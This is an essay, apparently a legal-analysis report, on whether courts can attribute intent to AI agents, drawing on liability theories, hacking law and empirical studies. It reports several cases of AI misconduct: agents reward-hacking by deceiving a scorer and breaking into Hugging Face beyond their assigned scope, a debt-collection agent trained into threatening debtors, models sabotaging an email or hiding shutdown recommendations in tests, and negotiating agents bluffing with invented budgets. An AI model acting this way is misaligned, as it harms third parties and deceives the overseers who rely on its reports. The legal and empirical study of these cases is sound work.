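A court that wanted evidence of an agent's intent could have experts rerun the agent under altered conditions, which isn't possible with a human defendant. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a measure for use after an accident. They calculate the highest and lowest probability of the harmful event that any reasonable policy could have produced, and see where the agent falls between them:

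intention-quotient = (agent's probability − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

Suppose the debt collector could have frightened anywhere from 10% to 90% of debtors, and it frightened 80%. Its quotient is 70 ÷ 80, or about 0.88, which is strong evidence if the court has set the threshold at, say, 0.75. If the gap between the highest and lowest figures is very small, the agent had little influence and the quotient is uninformative. When the evidence is unclear, the method is to generate similar scenarios, such as a collision in which the car had been driving more slowly, and average over them. But the quotient measures only how close the agent came to making the event as likely as possible. A side effect that accompanied every threat would score as high as the fear, so this method can't replace the causal tests.

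*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The researchers registered their plan in advance and placed 23 language models in 11 simulated workplaces. Each workplace gave the model a chance to do something people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended shutting the AI down. The researchers varied 12 features of these situations independently, collected 628,653 samples, and used language models to judge whether misconduct had occurred.

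One of the 12 features, whether the misconduct would work, comes close to the test of intent. In one workplace, a user asks the model to send an email opposing a purchase, and the model can fail to send it. In some versions, the user's calendar shows a meeting with the recipient later that day, so the information will get through anyway. A model that withholds the email to suppress the information should send it in those versions. Across the experiment, however, this feature had only small effects. Giving a model a goal, or creating a conflict between its goal and what the humans wanted, had much larger effects. In 92% of the cases where those two features had a clear effect, they increased misconduct, as expected.

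Järviniemi and colleagues treat this as some evidence that consequences didn't strongly drive the misconduct, and that the models responded more to whatever stood out in the story. That would make intent harder for a prosecutor to prove, because it is hard to say an agent acted for the sake of a result if it behaves the same way whether or not its act will succeed.

The evidence is fairly weak, though. The researchers don't know whether the models noticed that the act would be futile, and the hints that it would be were often subtler than the hints about conflicts, which could run to several paragraphs. The researchers typically saw no misconduct at first, so they adjusted the workplaces until it appeared. Some models also recognised that they were in a test. The most capable models in the study, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are older than the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The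 study also found no clear trend in how strategically models behave as they become more capable.

Even a large change in behaviour that looks like sabotage can have an innocent explanation. In the email workplace, recent Claude models withheld the email almost only when their goal conflicted with the user's. In the transcripts, they often stopped to ask the user for clarification, as a careful human assistant might have done.

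### What the agent wrote, and what is inside it

An agent's written reasoning can show which outcome it was pursuing and what it expected to happen when its behaviour alone leaves this unclear. Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", told it that the user would do so only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it had to get the user to say "monkey" first. This reasoning is persuasive because GPT-4's behaviour matched it. Once the user had said "monkey", GPT-4 moved on to "banana".

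Without that match, written reasoning is weaker evidence of intent than a confession. A single score for a whole run reinforces the reasoning along with the action, whether or not one led to the other. A model can therefore write down a reason that didn't influence what it did, or leave out one that did. If the developer of the debt collector had penalised any mention of fear, the agent might have learned to stop writing about fear while continuing to cause it. Outsiders may also lack the full text. Järviniemi and colleagues had only summaries of the reasoning, or none at all, for many of the models in their experiment.

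An investigator can check whether a passage the agent wrote affected what it did by deleting or changing the passage and letting the agent continue. If the agent threatens the debtor either way, its sentence about frightening her explains little. In the Hugging Face transcripts, agents wrote that the attack was out of scope and then went ahead. Such a remark is good evidence that the agent could recognise the limits of its task, but weaker evidence of why it crossed them.

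Investigators can also look inside the agent. In the English case *R v Moloney*, the trial judge reminded the jury that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" to see his intent. Ashton points out that algorithms are different, because an expert with access can examine the probability an agent assigned to a result. This is easy if the agent stores that probability as a number. A language model has no labelled place for its intentions, but some useful measurements are possible.

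Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model whose internal numbers anyone can download and examine. They gave it choices between doing some harm and losing a goal, labelled A and B, and read the model's internal score for each letter instead of waiting for an answer. The difference between the two scores converts into a probability in the same way as the scores of a reward model. When the model then had to act, this measurement predicted almost perfectly whether it would make the harmful tool call.

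The researchers also had the model compare goals by importance and, separately, harms by severity. The sum of these two ratings accounted for more than half of the variation in the model's choices on conflicts the researchers had held back. The model seems to have traded goals off against harms fairly consistently, and a court would learn more about its reasons from that than from a count of harmful acts.

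A low rate of harm can mislead a court about an agent's intentions. When the model had to discover the conflict by reading through a mailbox, it did less harm, mostly because it never got as far as a decision. It rarely refused, so the low rate was not a sign of good intentions.

Jaipersaud and Creager tested only one model, and it is much less capable than the agents of July 2026. Their method also requires access to the model's probabilities, which anyone can get from an open model. For an unreleased model, like the research model that made up most of the Hugging Face attackers, a court would need the developer to provide that access, voluntarily or under an order.

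## Whether the law should ascribe intentions to AI agents

Suppose the tests show that the debt-collection agent threatened a woman with arrest in order to frighten her. Because she can't sue the agent, that finding matters legally only if it changes what a court can do to the developer, the collection company or the clerk. Writers on AI liability disagree about whether it should.

### What each side assumes

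Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that today's AI agents don't have intentions the way humans do. Many legal rules depend on intention, so a company might escape them by giving an employee's work to an AI agent. To prevent this, they would hold the people who design, maintain and use the agent to objective standards. Where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human being, they would ask only whether those people acted reasonably. They would keep rules that are already stricter than this, such as those for trustees.

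They think the law can drop the requirement to prove a mental state because courts impose it mainly to protect human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the Supreme Court held that a state can't convict someone for online threats without showing that he had some awareness of how threatening his words were. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, people unsure what counts as a threat would censor themselves. An AI program has no liberty to protect, and it doesn't censor itself for fear of prosecution.

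Gervais and Nay agree that agents lack minds in any conventional sense, but they think the law can still ascribe intentions to them. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said it had been a joke. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer. American statutes also bind companies to contracts that their software makes without human review. They conclude from such examples that legal intent has always been a tool for allocating responsibility. A court can therefore treat an agent's conduct as intentional for one rule and not for another, with a human or a company bearing the liability.

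Gervais and Nay's examples support this only in part. Zehmer had a mind, though the court declined to examine what he was thinking. With automated contracts, they themselves say that the intent comes from the decision to deploy the software, which people make.

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose a more limited fiction. A court would describe the agent as if it had aims, foresight and standards of care, but would use each description only as evidence about people. The goal built into the agent is evidence of what its developer intended. Its predictions, including any warnings in its logs, are evidence of what the developer could foresee, and its safeguards are evidence of how much care the developer took. They call this fiction "permeable" because the court looks through it to the people behind the agent, whereas a corporation's legal personality often shields the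 people behind it.

In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The court draws a graph of the people, companies and agents involved and rates each link as heavy, moderate or light. If the developer prioritized fast data-gathering over legality, and the logs contained warnings of probable infringement, the developer's link is heavy and the user's is light. If the user told the agent to bypass the access restrictions on a competitor's research portal, the user's link is heavy too.

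| | Ayres and Balkin | Gervais and Nay | Mukherjee and Chang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent have intentions? | No | Not as humans do, but its conduct can count as intentional | No, but it imitates human agency |
| What does the court examine? | Whether people took reasonable care | The agent's conduct and setting, rule by rule | The agent's design and logs, as evidence of human fault |
| Who is the likeliest defendant for the debt collector's threats? | Anyone who was careless | The collection company, which put the agent to work | The developer, which chose the reward and saw the threats increase |

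Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of "metaphysical denial", but they disagree less than this suggests. Ayres and Balkin would also let courts ascribe intentions to AI programs "where necessary", by presuming that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Like Ashton's broad definition of aim, this presumption is flawed because it would treat the agent as intending a debtor's foreseeable illness as well as her fear.

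### Two experiments on persistence and bargaining

Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to test whether AI agents show the kinds of behavior that courts use to infer intent in people. In one, an agent had to build a small web server with a login system despite repeated failures. Components were missing, the agent was denied access to files, other programs were using the connections it needed, and its settings became corrupted halfway through. They ran 50 trials, varying the order and severity of the failures at random.

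When a command failed, the agent almost never just repeated it, but tried something else. It never switched to a different objective, even in trials where it gave up. It succeeded more often when all four kinds of failure occurred together than when the failures were mild. Gervais and Nay think this is because small repairs were hopeless, so the agent started over, sometimes in another programming language.

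In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence in 100 separate sessions. One had instructions to keep the cost down and get access to the source code, and the other to maximise revenue and protect its intellectual property. Neither had a template or script. Every session ended in agreement, typically in fewer than half the permitted rounds, and the agents came up with terms that weren't in their instructions. They also made up budget limits and cost constraints, although nobody had told them to bluff.

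Gervais and Nay acknowledge that they tested only some aspects of autonomy and persistence in controlled settings, and that their results don't represent all AI systems or establish moral agency. They also disclose that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, set up and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with little human direction. They present this as a further sign of autonomy, but it also means that an AI system made many of the early judgements about how another had behaved.

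A more serious problem is that persistence shows only that an agent has a goal, and the harm is rarely the goal. A debt collector that never stops pursuing payment looks equally persistent whether it uses the debtor's fear to get paid or causes that fear as a side effect. The invented budget limits are better evidence, since a false limit is useful only if the other side believes it. But human negotiators often bluff about their budgets, and a model could have learned to do the same from its training text without working out what a bluff would achieve. The experimenters could have tested this by telling the agent that its counterpart already knew its real budget and seeing whether it still bluffed.

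### The five factors and the Hugging Face agents

Gervais and Nay ask courts to weigh five factors: how far the agent acted on its own initiative, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its design led people to rely on it, how opaque its behaviour is, and how risky the setting is. The Hugging Face intrusion is a good test of these factors, though Gervais and Nay don't apply them to it.

The evidence that the agents acted on their own initiative is very strong. They coordinated and attacked without instructions, and they found previously unknown weaknesses in the software around them. OpenAI calls this the first known case of an "automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization".

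Whether the agents persisted in their goal depends on what the goal was. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward, who denies that the agent went rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." On this view, the goal was to pass the test, and the agents pursued it for days. But OpenAI says that messages from other agents caused the models "to deviate from their goal". If the goal was to build an attack from the specified weakness, many agents abandoned it, unlike the agent in the web-server experiment, which never abandoned its goal.

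Reliance is absent because Hugging Face never trusted these agents or knowingly dealt with them. The debt collector would involve much more reliance, since its threats work only on people who believe them.

Opacity is harder to judge. OpenAI says the models were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about deceiving the scorer, and investigators could reconstruct much of the attack, but how far training contributed is still uncertain. Opacity is also a strange factor to include, because being hard to understand doesn't make an agent's actions more purposeful. Gervais and Nay argue that it is unfair to demand proof of a specific human intention when even the developer can't explain what its system did, but that may instead be a good reason to ease the claimant's burden of proof.

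The settings Gervais and Nay mention are finance, healthcare, education and products that children use. OpenAI's internal test isn't among them, but they include setting as a factor because of the risk, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability with reduced safeguards.

One factor clearly favours treating the break-in as intentional, one is missing, and the other three are open to argument. Gervais and Nay don't weight the factors, so two careful judges could reach opposite conclusions. The causal tests of intent are more decisive, at least for the many agents that were trying to learn how the scorer worked. Those agents broke in as a means to that end, so by these tests they intended the break-in.

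### Harms that only intent-based rules cover

If nobody counts as having intended the harm, how much less a claimant can recover depends on the legal rule. Copyright infringement doesn't require intent, but American law raises the maximum statutory award from $30,000 to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful. If an agent copied 1,000 works and no one had acted wilfully, the maximum would be $30 million instead of $150 million.

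A public figure who sues for defamation must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, so the publisher's mental state can decide the case. If a chatbot invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a politician, there may be no human who knew about it. Ayres and Balkin would compare the chatbot to a badly designed product and ask whether its designers took reasonable steps to prevent such output.

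The politician would then have an easier case against the chatbot's developer than against a newspaper. Ayres and Balkin accept this because fear of lawsuits can't silence a program. But a developer that fears lawsuits may make its chatbot refuse to discuss politicians' misconduct at all, including misconduct that really happened. Ayres and Balkin reply that courts don't protect malicious speakers just because listeners want to hear them. This doesn't answer the objection, since listeners would lose accurate information too.

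The objection is even stronger in criminal law, because the people who would go to prison do have liberty to protect. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended that. A court can't replace "intentionally" with "carelessly", but a legislature could. Ayres and Balkin cite a 2023 Senate bill that would have removed the intent requirement for securities violations involving AI, unless the defendant had taken reasonable steps to prevent them.

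Gervais and Nay's approach wouldn't help a prosecutor here either, since they refuse to ascribe guilty minds to machines and would look instead at whether people deployed them recklessly. If Hugging Face brought a civil claim under the same Act, Gervais and Nay could treat the agents' conduct as intentional. But American courts generally read a statute's words the same way in civil and criminal cases, so it would be hard to give "intentionally" two meanings. Mukherjee and Chang point to the rule that a person who wilfully causes an innocent intermediary to commit a crime is guilty of it. That rule would cover someone who sent an agent to hack a rival, but not a company whose agents did so against its wishes.

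Ascribing intent is most useful in an ordinary civil claim for deceit, which usually requires that someone knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. The collection company saw only recovery figures, so none of its staff knew about the threats. Under Gervais and Nay's approach, a court could treat the threats as intentional and hold the company liable, as it would be for a salesman's lies.

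Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, the same company could be liable if it should have checked the conversations. Threats appeared in 11% of them, so reading 20 conversations would have given the company about a 90% chance of finding a threat. The debtors could therefore recover their losses either way, but a finding of intent would leave the company with fewer defences and could expose it to punitive damages.

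### Whether companies could blame the agent

A company accused of harm might welcome a finding that its agent had its own intentions, because it could then try to blame the agent. OpenAI has described the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and a defence lawyer could use that description. Gervais and Nay argue that ascribing intent blocks this defence, because courts would attribute the agent's conduct to the company. They cite *Anderson v. TikTok*, in which an appeals court treated an algorithm's recommendation of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" as TikTok's own expression. They admit that the court didn't base this on any theory of machine intent.

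Their argument relies on the law of employers' liability for their employees, which has an exception that companies could use. Employers generally aren't liable for what employees do outside the scope of their jobs, and that scope depends partly on the employee's purpose. OpenAI had told its agents to use only the specified weakness. Its lawyers could compare agents that noted the attack was out of scope and attacked anyway to a courier who takes the company van to rob a bank. Hugging Face would reply that the agents were still trying to pass OpenAI's test, and that employers are often liable when employees do assigned work in a forbidden way. Hugging Face probably has the better argument, but the court would have to consider both.

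Mukherjee and Chang see an earlier obstacle, which is that a legal agency relationship requires consent from both sides and an AI system can't give it. Their approach avoids the dispute about scope because they use the agent's aims only as evidence about people. But some victims may get nothing, because Mukherjee and Chang would find no fault if the safeguards were sound and neither reasonable inquiry by the developer nor the agent's own predictions had revealed the risk. They also concede that when thousands of agents with different owners influence one another, it may be impossible to trace the harm to any one owner's choices. Tracing the harm is easier in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI ran all the agents.

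### The comparison with corporations

Corporations are the best precedent for ascribing intent to something without a mind. In *United States v. Bank of New England*, a 1987 case about unreported cash withdrawals, an appeals court approved of adding together what different employees knew. If one employee knew about a withdrawal and another knew that the bank had to report it, the bank counted as knowing both.

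But each piece of that knowledge belonged to a person. In the Hugging Face case, some of the most incriminating knowledge was in agents' transcripts that nobody at OpenAI was reading at the time. Everything OpenAI's staff knew on 11 July, added together, doesn't amount to knowing that the agents were inside Hugging Face.

Mukherjee and Chang would fill this gap with constructive knowledge, treating a developer as if it knew whatever its system's logs had flagged. They compare the developer to a drug company, which can't call a side effect unforeseeable when its own clinical data predicted it. The comparison works well for foreseeability, but constructive knowledge is what someone should have known, which is a standard for negligence. A court that treated it as actual knowledge would be punishing carelessness as if it were knowing wrongdoing.

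Before the tests restarted on 7 July, some of OpenAI's staff knew about the agents' message board, and others knew that agents had taken control of an internal service. Under the approach in the bank case, a court could combine what the staff knew and treat OpenAI as having known both facts, without relying on any fiction about AI.

AI agents could instead be compared to animals, which pursue goals and adapt to obstacles, yet courts hold their keepers liable without asking what the animals intended. Gervais and Nay reply that people design an AI system's objectives but not an animal's. That is a good reason to look closely at the designers, but it doesn't explain why a court needs to ascribe an intention to the system as well.

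Mukherjee and Chang rely on this difference when they treat a reward function like a corporate policy, and so as evidence of what the developer wanted. However, a company normally knows what its policies permit, whereas OpenAI learned only after the intrusion that it had rewarded an agent for copying the software library the agent was meant to recreate.

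## Whether rewarding a behaviour amounts to intending it

The debt-collection agent learned to threaten people because threats earned points, and its developer decided what earned points. It's tempting to conclude that the developer intended the threats. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, builds a theory of liability on that link. Hilbert studies communication and data at the University of California, Davis, and has testified as an expert in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI. His argument runs roughly like this:

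1. Every machine-learning system works towards an objective, and a human being has to specify that objective before learning can begin.
2. Specifying it is an intentional act. So are the later choices of training data, safeguards, setting and prompt.
3. Everything the system does descends from those choices, including behaviour that nobody foresaw.
4. Responsibility for what the system does therefore runs back along the chain to the people who made the choices.

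The argument doesn't depend on the agent's goals, so it isn't affected by the objection that a reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal. The first premise also holds up well, even though developers increasingly use one model to score another. Hilbert says this lengthens the chain of human input without breaking it, because somebody still has to set up the scoring model. In his view, the chain would break only if a system could rewrite its own objective until no human input remained, which no existing system can do.

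Hilbert uses dice to answer the objection that developers can't predict what a model will do. A manufacturer who makes a die that can land only one way intends that result, but one who makes a fair die has chosen only the odds, so he is at most reckless or negligent about any harm a roll causes. Responsibility depends on how specific the intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. Suppose that rolling the same number five times in a row would cause damage. Hilbert puts the chance at 0.01%, which is right for five sixes, but the chance of five matching rolls is about 0.08%. He thinks a clear warning might be enough to shift responsibility to the person who keeps rolling.

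On this view, a language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides, which the developer has weighted through training. The developer's reward raised the debt collector's rate of threats from 2% at the start of training to 11% by the end.

### From "traceable" to "intended"

Tracing a result back to an intentional act doesn't show that anyone intended the result. If a woman deliberately teaches her nephew to drive and he runs someone over five years later, the accident can be traced to her lessons, but she didn't intend it.

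Hilbert doesn't really claim that rewarding a behaviour amounts to intending it. He says liability requires only that deliberate decisions made a category of harm foreseeable, and he grades the people in the chain of decisions from purpose down to negligence. That may be a sensible way to decide who should pay for carelessness. But where a rule requires intent, a court can use the chain only to identify whom to question, and must still establish what those people intended.

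He tries to narrow the gap between rewarding a behaviour and intending it with a remark by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it nonsense to deny intending "the means you take to your chosen end". But the agent took these means, not the developer, and perhaps nobody at the developer knew. Hilbert's account of the Hugging Face intrusion has the same weakness. He describes OpenAI as having asked only for a good score, although the agents' instructions also told them to use only the specified vulnerability.

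Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) argues that an action can be intentional under one description and not under another. Suppose a man is sawing a plank that belongs to Smith, but he thinks it is his own. "Sawing a plank" and "sawing Smith's plank" describe the same movements, but his action is intentional only under the first description.

Training can be described in several ways too. When the debt collector recovered $300 with a threat of arrest, the algorithm made that conversation more likely, so the developer was rewarding both the recovery and the threat. It rewarded the recovery intentionally, but it rewarded the threat intentionally only if someone there knew what the conversation contained, and perhaps not even then. Anscombe imagines a man who is paid to pump water to a house and who, after learning that the water is poisoned, keeps pumping because he wants his wages. She thinks he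 doesn't poison the household intentionally, though she isn't excusing him.

An English jury could disagree with her about the man at the pump. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a father lost his temper and threw his baby son, who died of a fractured skull. The House of Lords held that a jury may find intent in such a case only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant realised it. The trial judge had spoken of a "substantial risk", which was too weak a test, so the Lords replaced the murder conviction with manslaughter.

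Virtual certainty is awkward to apply to an agent that deals with thousands of people. Any one debtor has an 11% chance of receiving a threat, but if the agent talks to 100 debtors, the chance that it threatens none of them is less than one in 100,000. A developer who has read the logs can therefore be practically certain that the agent will threaten somebody, but not that it will threaten any particular debtor.

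*Woollin* involved only one victim, so it doesn't settle this. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, suggests limiting this kind of intent to cases where the defendant is practically certain of harming a particular person, or someone in a small group in one place. Otherwise, a company that digs a long tunnel, knowing from experience that some workers will get hurt, would count as intending their injuries. The debt collector's developer has a worse excuse than the tunnel company, because it could have penalised threats and still collected debts. That is a reason to call the risk unjustified, which matters for recklessness, but it doesn't make the harm the developer's purpose.

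### Three ways to reward a threat

Whether the developer intended the threats depends on how the threats came to earn points. If the developer's rubric awards points for mentioning arrest, the developer directly intends the threats. It does so even though it doesn't choose the words or the victims, just as a man who leaves a bomb in a market intends to harm people without knowing who will walk past.

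A developer might instead award points for "lawful firmness" but use a grading model that repeatedly scores threats as firmness. This developer rewards threats by mistake, like the man who thinks Smith's plank is his own. OpenAI seems to have been in a similar position when it rewarded an agent for copying the library it was supposed to recreate. The original debt collector is another such case, although the fault is simpler, since the developer rewarded the money collected and deducted nothing for lies.

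Once somebody notices that the grader rewards threats, a decision to keep using it is also a decision about threats, and the causal test that applies to agents can also be applied to the people in charge. Suppose the developer has saved two versions of its agent, one that threatens 2% of debtors and one that threatens 11%, and it releases the second. If it would have done so even if threats brought in no money, perhaps because the later version also writes better payment plans, the threats were a side effect. If it wanted the extra money and knew that threats were producing it, the threats were its means. Preferring to get the money without threats would be no defence, since most robbers would prefer that too.

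Training can strengthen habits that do nothing to increase the reward. Suppose the agent happens to mention the debtor's employer in several of its most successful conversations, though this has no effect on payment. Because one score covers the whole conversation, training can strengthen the remark along with everything else. Some debtors will take it as a hint that the agent is about to call their boss. The developer is still on Hilbert's chain, since its reward produced the habit, but nobody there set out to reward the remark, and reading the reward function would not reveal the habit. This case partly resembles one at OpenAI, which thinks its agents learned to cooperate without permission because the habit spread from teamwork it had deliberately trained.

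### How a company comes to have an intention

The developer is usually a company rather than the single person described so far, and courts have several ways of deciding what a company intended.

The oldest way to attribute intent to a company is through one of its people. English courts traditionally looked for someone senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind and will". American federal courts are less demanding, and attribute to a company the crimes of any employee who was doing their job and acting at least partly for the company's benefit. Under both rules, some individual must have had the intent. In a large AI company, one person may write the grader, another read a sample of transcripts, and a third approve the release, and quite possibly none of them intended a threat.

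Following the *Bank of New England* case, a court can add together the facts that different engineers knew. This helps less in proving a purpose, because a purpose isn't a collection of facts. American courts have been reluctant to attribute a purpose to a company when no single employee had it.

Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, suggests looking for a company's intentions in its systems, an approach she calls "systems intentionality". A system is a way of getting something done, so its design can show what the company was trying to do even if no employee had the whole plan in mind. A bank that charges one dead customer a fee has probably made a mistake, but if its billing process keeps charging dead customers for years after staff have pointed this out, the charges look like part of how the bank does business.

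Training fits this account well, because a company designs it to make some behaviour more common. If the debt collector's developer sees threats rise from 2% to 11% and leaves the reward unchanged, a court that followed Bant could find that the developer intended the threats, even though no employee wanted them.

OpenAI is a harder case because its system sometimes rewarded cheating, but the company also regularly looked for broken tasks and repaired them. A court would have to decide how serious this repair effort was before it could say what the rewards revealed about the company. It would also have to ask when OpenAI learned that its rewards were reinforcing cheating. Otherwise, Bant's approach would treat every lasting defect as intended.

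### Whose knowledge counts when a program acts

Courts have already had to look for the state of mind behind a program's decision. In April 2017, a fault on Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, cut off its supply of market prices. A program belonging to B2C2, a trading firm, then sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known it, but nobody at B2C2 had been watching when the program made the trades.

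In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal asked what the programmer of B2C2's trading program had known or believed from the time he wrote it until it made the trades. The court looked to him because the program was deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always led to the same output, so it could do only what he had told it to do. He had included an extreme price as a fallback for when the program had too little market data. The majority found that he had not been planning to exploit anyone's mistake, and B2C2 won. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

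The majority's rule works because the programmer could explain the number he had typed, but no one typed the debt collector's threats. Its engineer wrote a rule that rewarded recovering money, so asking what she was thinking that day would produce a lot of evidence about money and very little about threats. Her knowledge when she wrote the rule is also the wrong thing to examine, because the habit of making threats developed later and was recorded in the training logs. The trial judge partly anticipated this, remarking that the law would probably have to develop for computers that could be said to have minds of their own.

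For learned behaviour, the better question seems to be what the people responsible knew about the agent when they released it. This keeps the majority's focus on a real person's knowledge and changes only the date at which that knowledge is assessed. Mance's question is easier to answer, but a court using it would assess what someone should have realised rather than what anyone actually knew.

### The hacking statute, element by element

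The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is an example of a law that requires intent. Its broadest offence is intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and so obtaining information. In practice, almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected.

| Element | The agents | The people at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a protected computer | Yes, Hugging Face's production systems | Only through the agents |
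| No authorisation | Yes | Yes, Hugging Face had given them none |
| Intent to gain that access | Yes for many of them, by the causal tests | No sign of it |
| Information obtained | Yes, including five customer datasets | Only through the agents |

The agents satisfy every row of the table, but they can't be defendants. According to seldo's *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, the legal news site Above the Law solves the problem by attributing the purpose to the models. That provides an intention but leaves no one to prosecute for it.

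A prosecutor could perhaps describe OpenAI's intention more broadly, since the company deliberately set agents to attack computer programs, but that intention would still not be criminal. OpenAI planned to attack practice targets, which it was entitled to do, so there is no criminal intent to transfer. If a man shoots at one person and hits another, the law transfers his intent from the first to the second, but his original plan was already a crime.

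In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, suggest another possible basis for liability, a part of the Act that covers recklessly causing damage. In their view, running a model that is good at hacking, with its safeguards off and a link to outside networks, could count as disregarding a known risk. But the provision applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer and recklessly causes damage as a result, so recklessness about the access isn't enough. A neighbouring provision on sending harmful code doesn't require access, but it does require the damage to be intentional. A software developer who isn't a lawyer likewise writes on the blog seldo that "there's no such thing as negligently hacking someone."

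The same distinction answers Schneier's question about how the intrusion differs from the Morris worm. In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He wanted it to spread widely without slowing anything down. The worm checked whether each machine already had a copy, but Morris worried that administrators would defend their machines by making them falsely report one, so he had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check. Computers at universities and military sites crashed, and dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

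Morris argued that he had never intended any damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the appeals court held that he was guilty anyway, because in the version of the Act then in force "intentionally" applied to the access and not to the damage, and he had written the worm to get into other people's computers. Anscombe would say that he acted intentionally under the description "entering computers without permission", which was the description the statute used. As far as anyone knows, OpenAI's staff, unlike Morris, didn't even intend the entry.

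Cohen and colleagues cite *Morris* and *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* in support of liability. In *Bowen*, a court allowed a claim over a remote software update that had damaged customers' cars. Neither case is enough to support their conclusion, because Porsche meant to send its update to those cars, just as Morris meant his worm to enter other people's machines.

A company can't always escape liability by avoiding knowledge of what its agents might do. Alston & Bird's legal advisory *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) points out that courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. It distinguishes three situations. A user who tells an agent to hack someone is guilty, much as if he had used any other tool. If he gives a vague instruction to an agent with known hacking skills, liability may depend on how foreseeable the break-in was. If neither the developer nor the operator could have expected the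 break-in, criminal intent is very hard to prove unless they ignored warnings or disabled safety controls.

OpenAI had warnings from June and had reduced its safeguards, so its case doesn't exactly match the last situation. It had also left its chain-of-thought monitors off for these tests, but there is no evidence that it did so to avoid confirming something it suspected, which is what deliberate ignorance usually means. Even proof of deliberate ignorance would establish only that OpenAI knew, and a court would still have to decide whether knowledge is enough where the Act says "intentionally".

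The best-known lawsuit over an AI agent's access to a website is about permission. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose browser agent logged into customers' Amazon accounts with the customers' consent but against Amazon's wishes. A trial judge thought Amazon would probably succeed on some of its claims and ordered Perplexity to stop for the time being, but, as Alston & Bird notes, an appeals court suspended that order while it considered the case. Perplexity wanted its agent to log in, so the case doesn't test what happens when an agent goes somewhere its maker didn't intend.

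### Can a harm leave nobody liable?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three changes to fill this gap. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, also argues that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and that Congress may need to act.

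If an employee of OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal test, the company would probably have had to pay. According to seldo, Weil reasons that the company can't be held liable in the same way for a model's actions, because a model is neither a person nor an employee.

British law may have a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* notes that the Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990, and asks whether it should be an offence to recklessly or negligently release a system capable of serious hacking.

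Other lawyers think existing law is sufficient. Cohen and colleagues believe that reduced safeguards could expose a company to both prosecution and a civil claim under the hacking statute. They also point to an executive order of June 2026 that directed the Attorney General to prioritise cases in which people use AI to break into computers. But the order can't supply a missing element of the offence, and its wording fits people who send agents to hack better than companies whose agents hack against instructions. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, looks instead to the strict liability that tort law already imposes on activities such as blasting with dynamite. He admits that courts have traditionally reserved it for risks of physical harm.

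Much of this disagreement is about different kinds of law. Weil is persuasive where a law requires intent, as the hacking statute does, and only the agent intended the act. His warning is much less persuasive as a claim about every lawsuit, since a victim who can prove carelessness doesn't need to prove intent. Since January 2026, California has also barred defendants in civil cases from escaping liability simply because an AI acted autonomously, but the claimant must still prove whatever fault the claim requires, including intent where it applies. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reported at the end of September that OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, so a court may soon have to address the issue further.

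### Prices that rise without an agreement

A reward can work exactly as its owner hoped and still produce a harm that the law doesn't cover. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a market in which learning programs set the prices. Each program started with no knowledge of the market and received its seller's profit as its reward signal. It could see the latest prices but couldn't send messages. Over hundreds of thousands of rounds, the programs learned to keep prices well above the competitive level. In most set-ups, their profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. If a seller would earn $100 under competition and $150 under monopoly, that means $135 to $145.

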